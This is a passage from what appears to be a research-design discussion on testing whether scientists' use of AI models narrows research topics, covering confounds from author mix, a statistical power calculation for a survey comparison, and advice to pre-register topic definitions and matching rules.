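No single result settles the question. If researchers who get ideas from models and those who use models only for editing change equally, the editors may have followed the others into the same topics. The analyst should therefore check whether the idea users moved first. If the narrowing disappears when the mix of authors is held constant, AI advice was not its main cause, unless AI use itself changed who publishes, for example by making it easier for newcomers to write papers.

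The survey comparison also needs enough papers. With n papers from each of the two groups in each of the two periods, the smallest difference in dispersion that it has an 80% chance of detecting is about

5.6σ × √(4/n)

With 300 papers per group in each period and σ again at 5% of the mean distance, the smallest detectable difference is 3.2%. If Daa is 0.8 and 60% of the idea users' later papers are AI-led, but none of the other group's are, the expected difference is 7.2%, which is large enough to detect. If Daa is 0.95, the expected difference is only 1.8%, and detecting it would require about 970 papers per group in each period.

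The analyst should publish the topic definitions, matching rules and detection limits before calculating the trends, because so many choices could affect the result. The strongest evidence of an AI effect would be convergence in research questions that begins after 2022, is larger among people who get ideas from models, appears across funders and employers, and moves towards topics that the models suggested but funders had not requested. The analyses of public papers could begin now. The survey should not wait for them to show a narrowing, because AI could be preventing the field from broadening.
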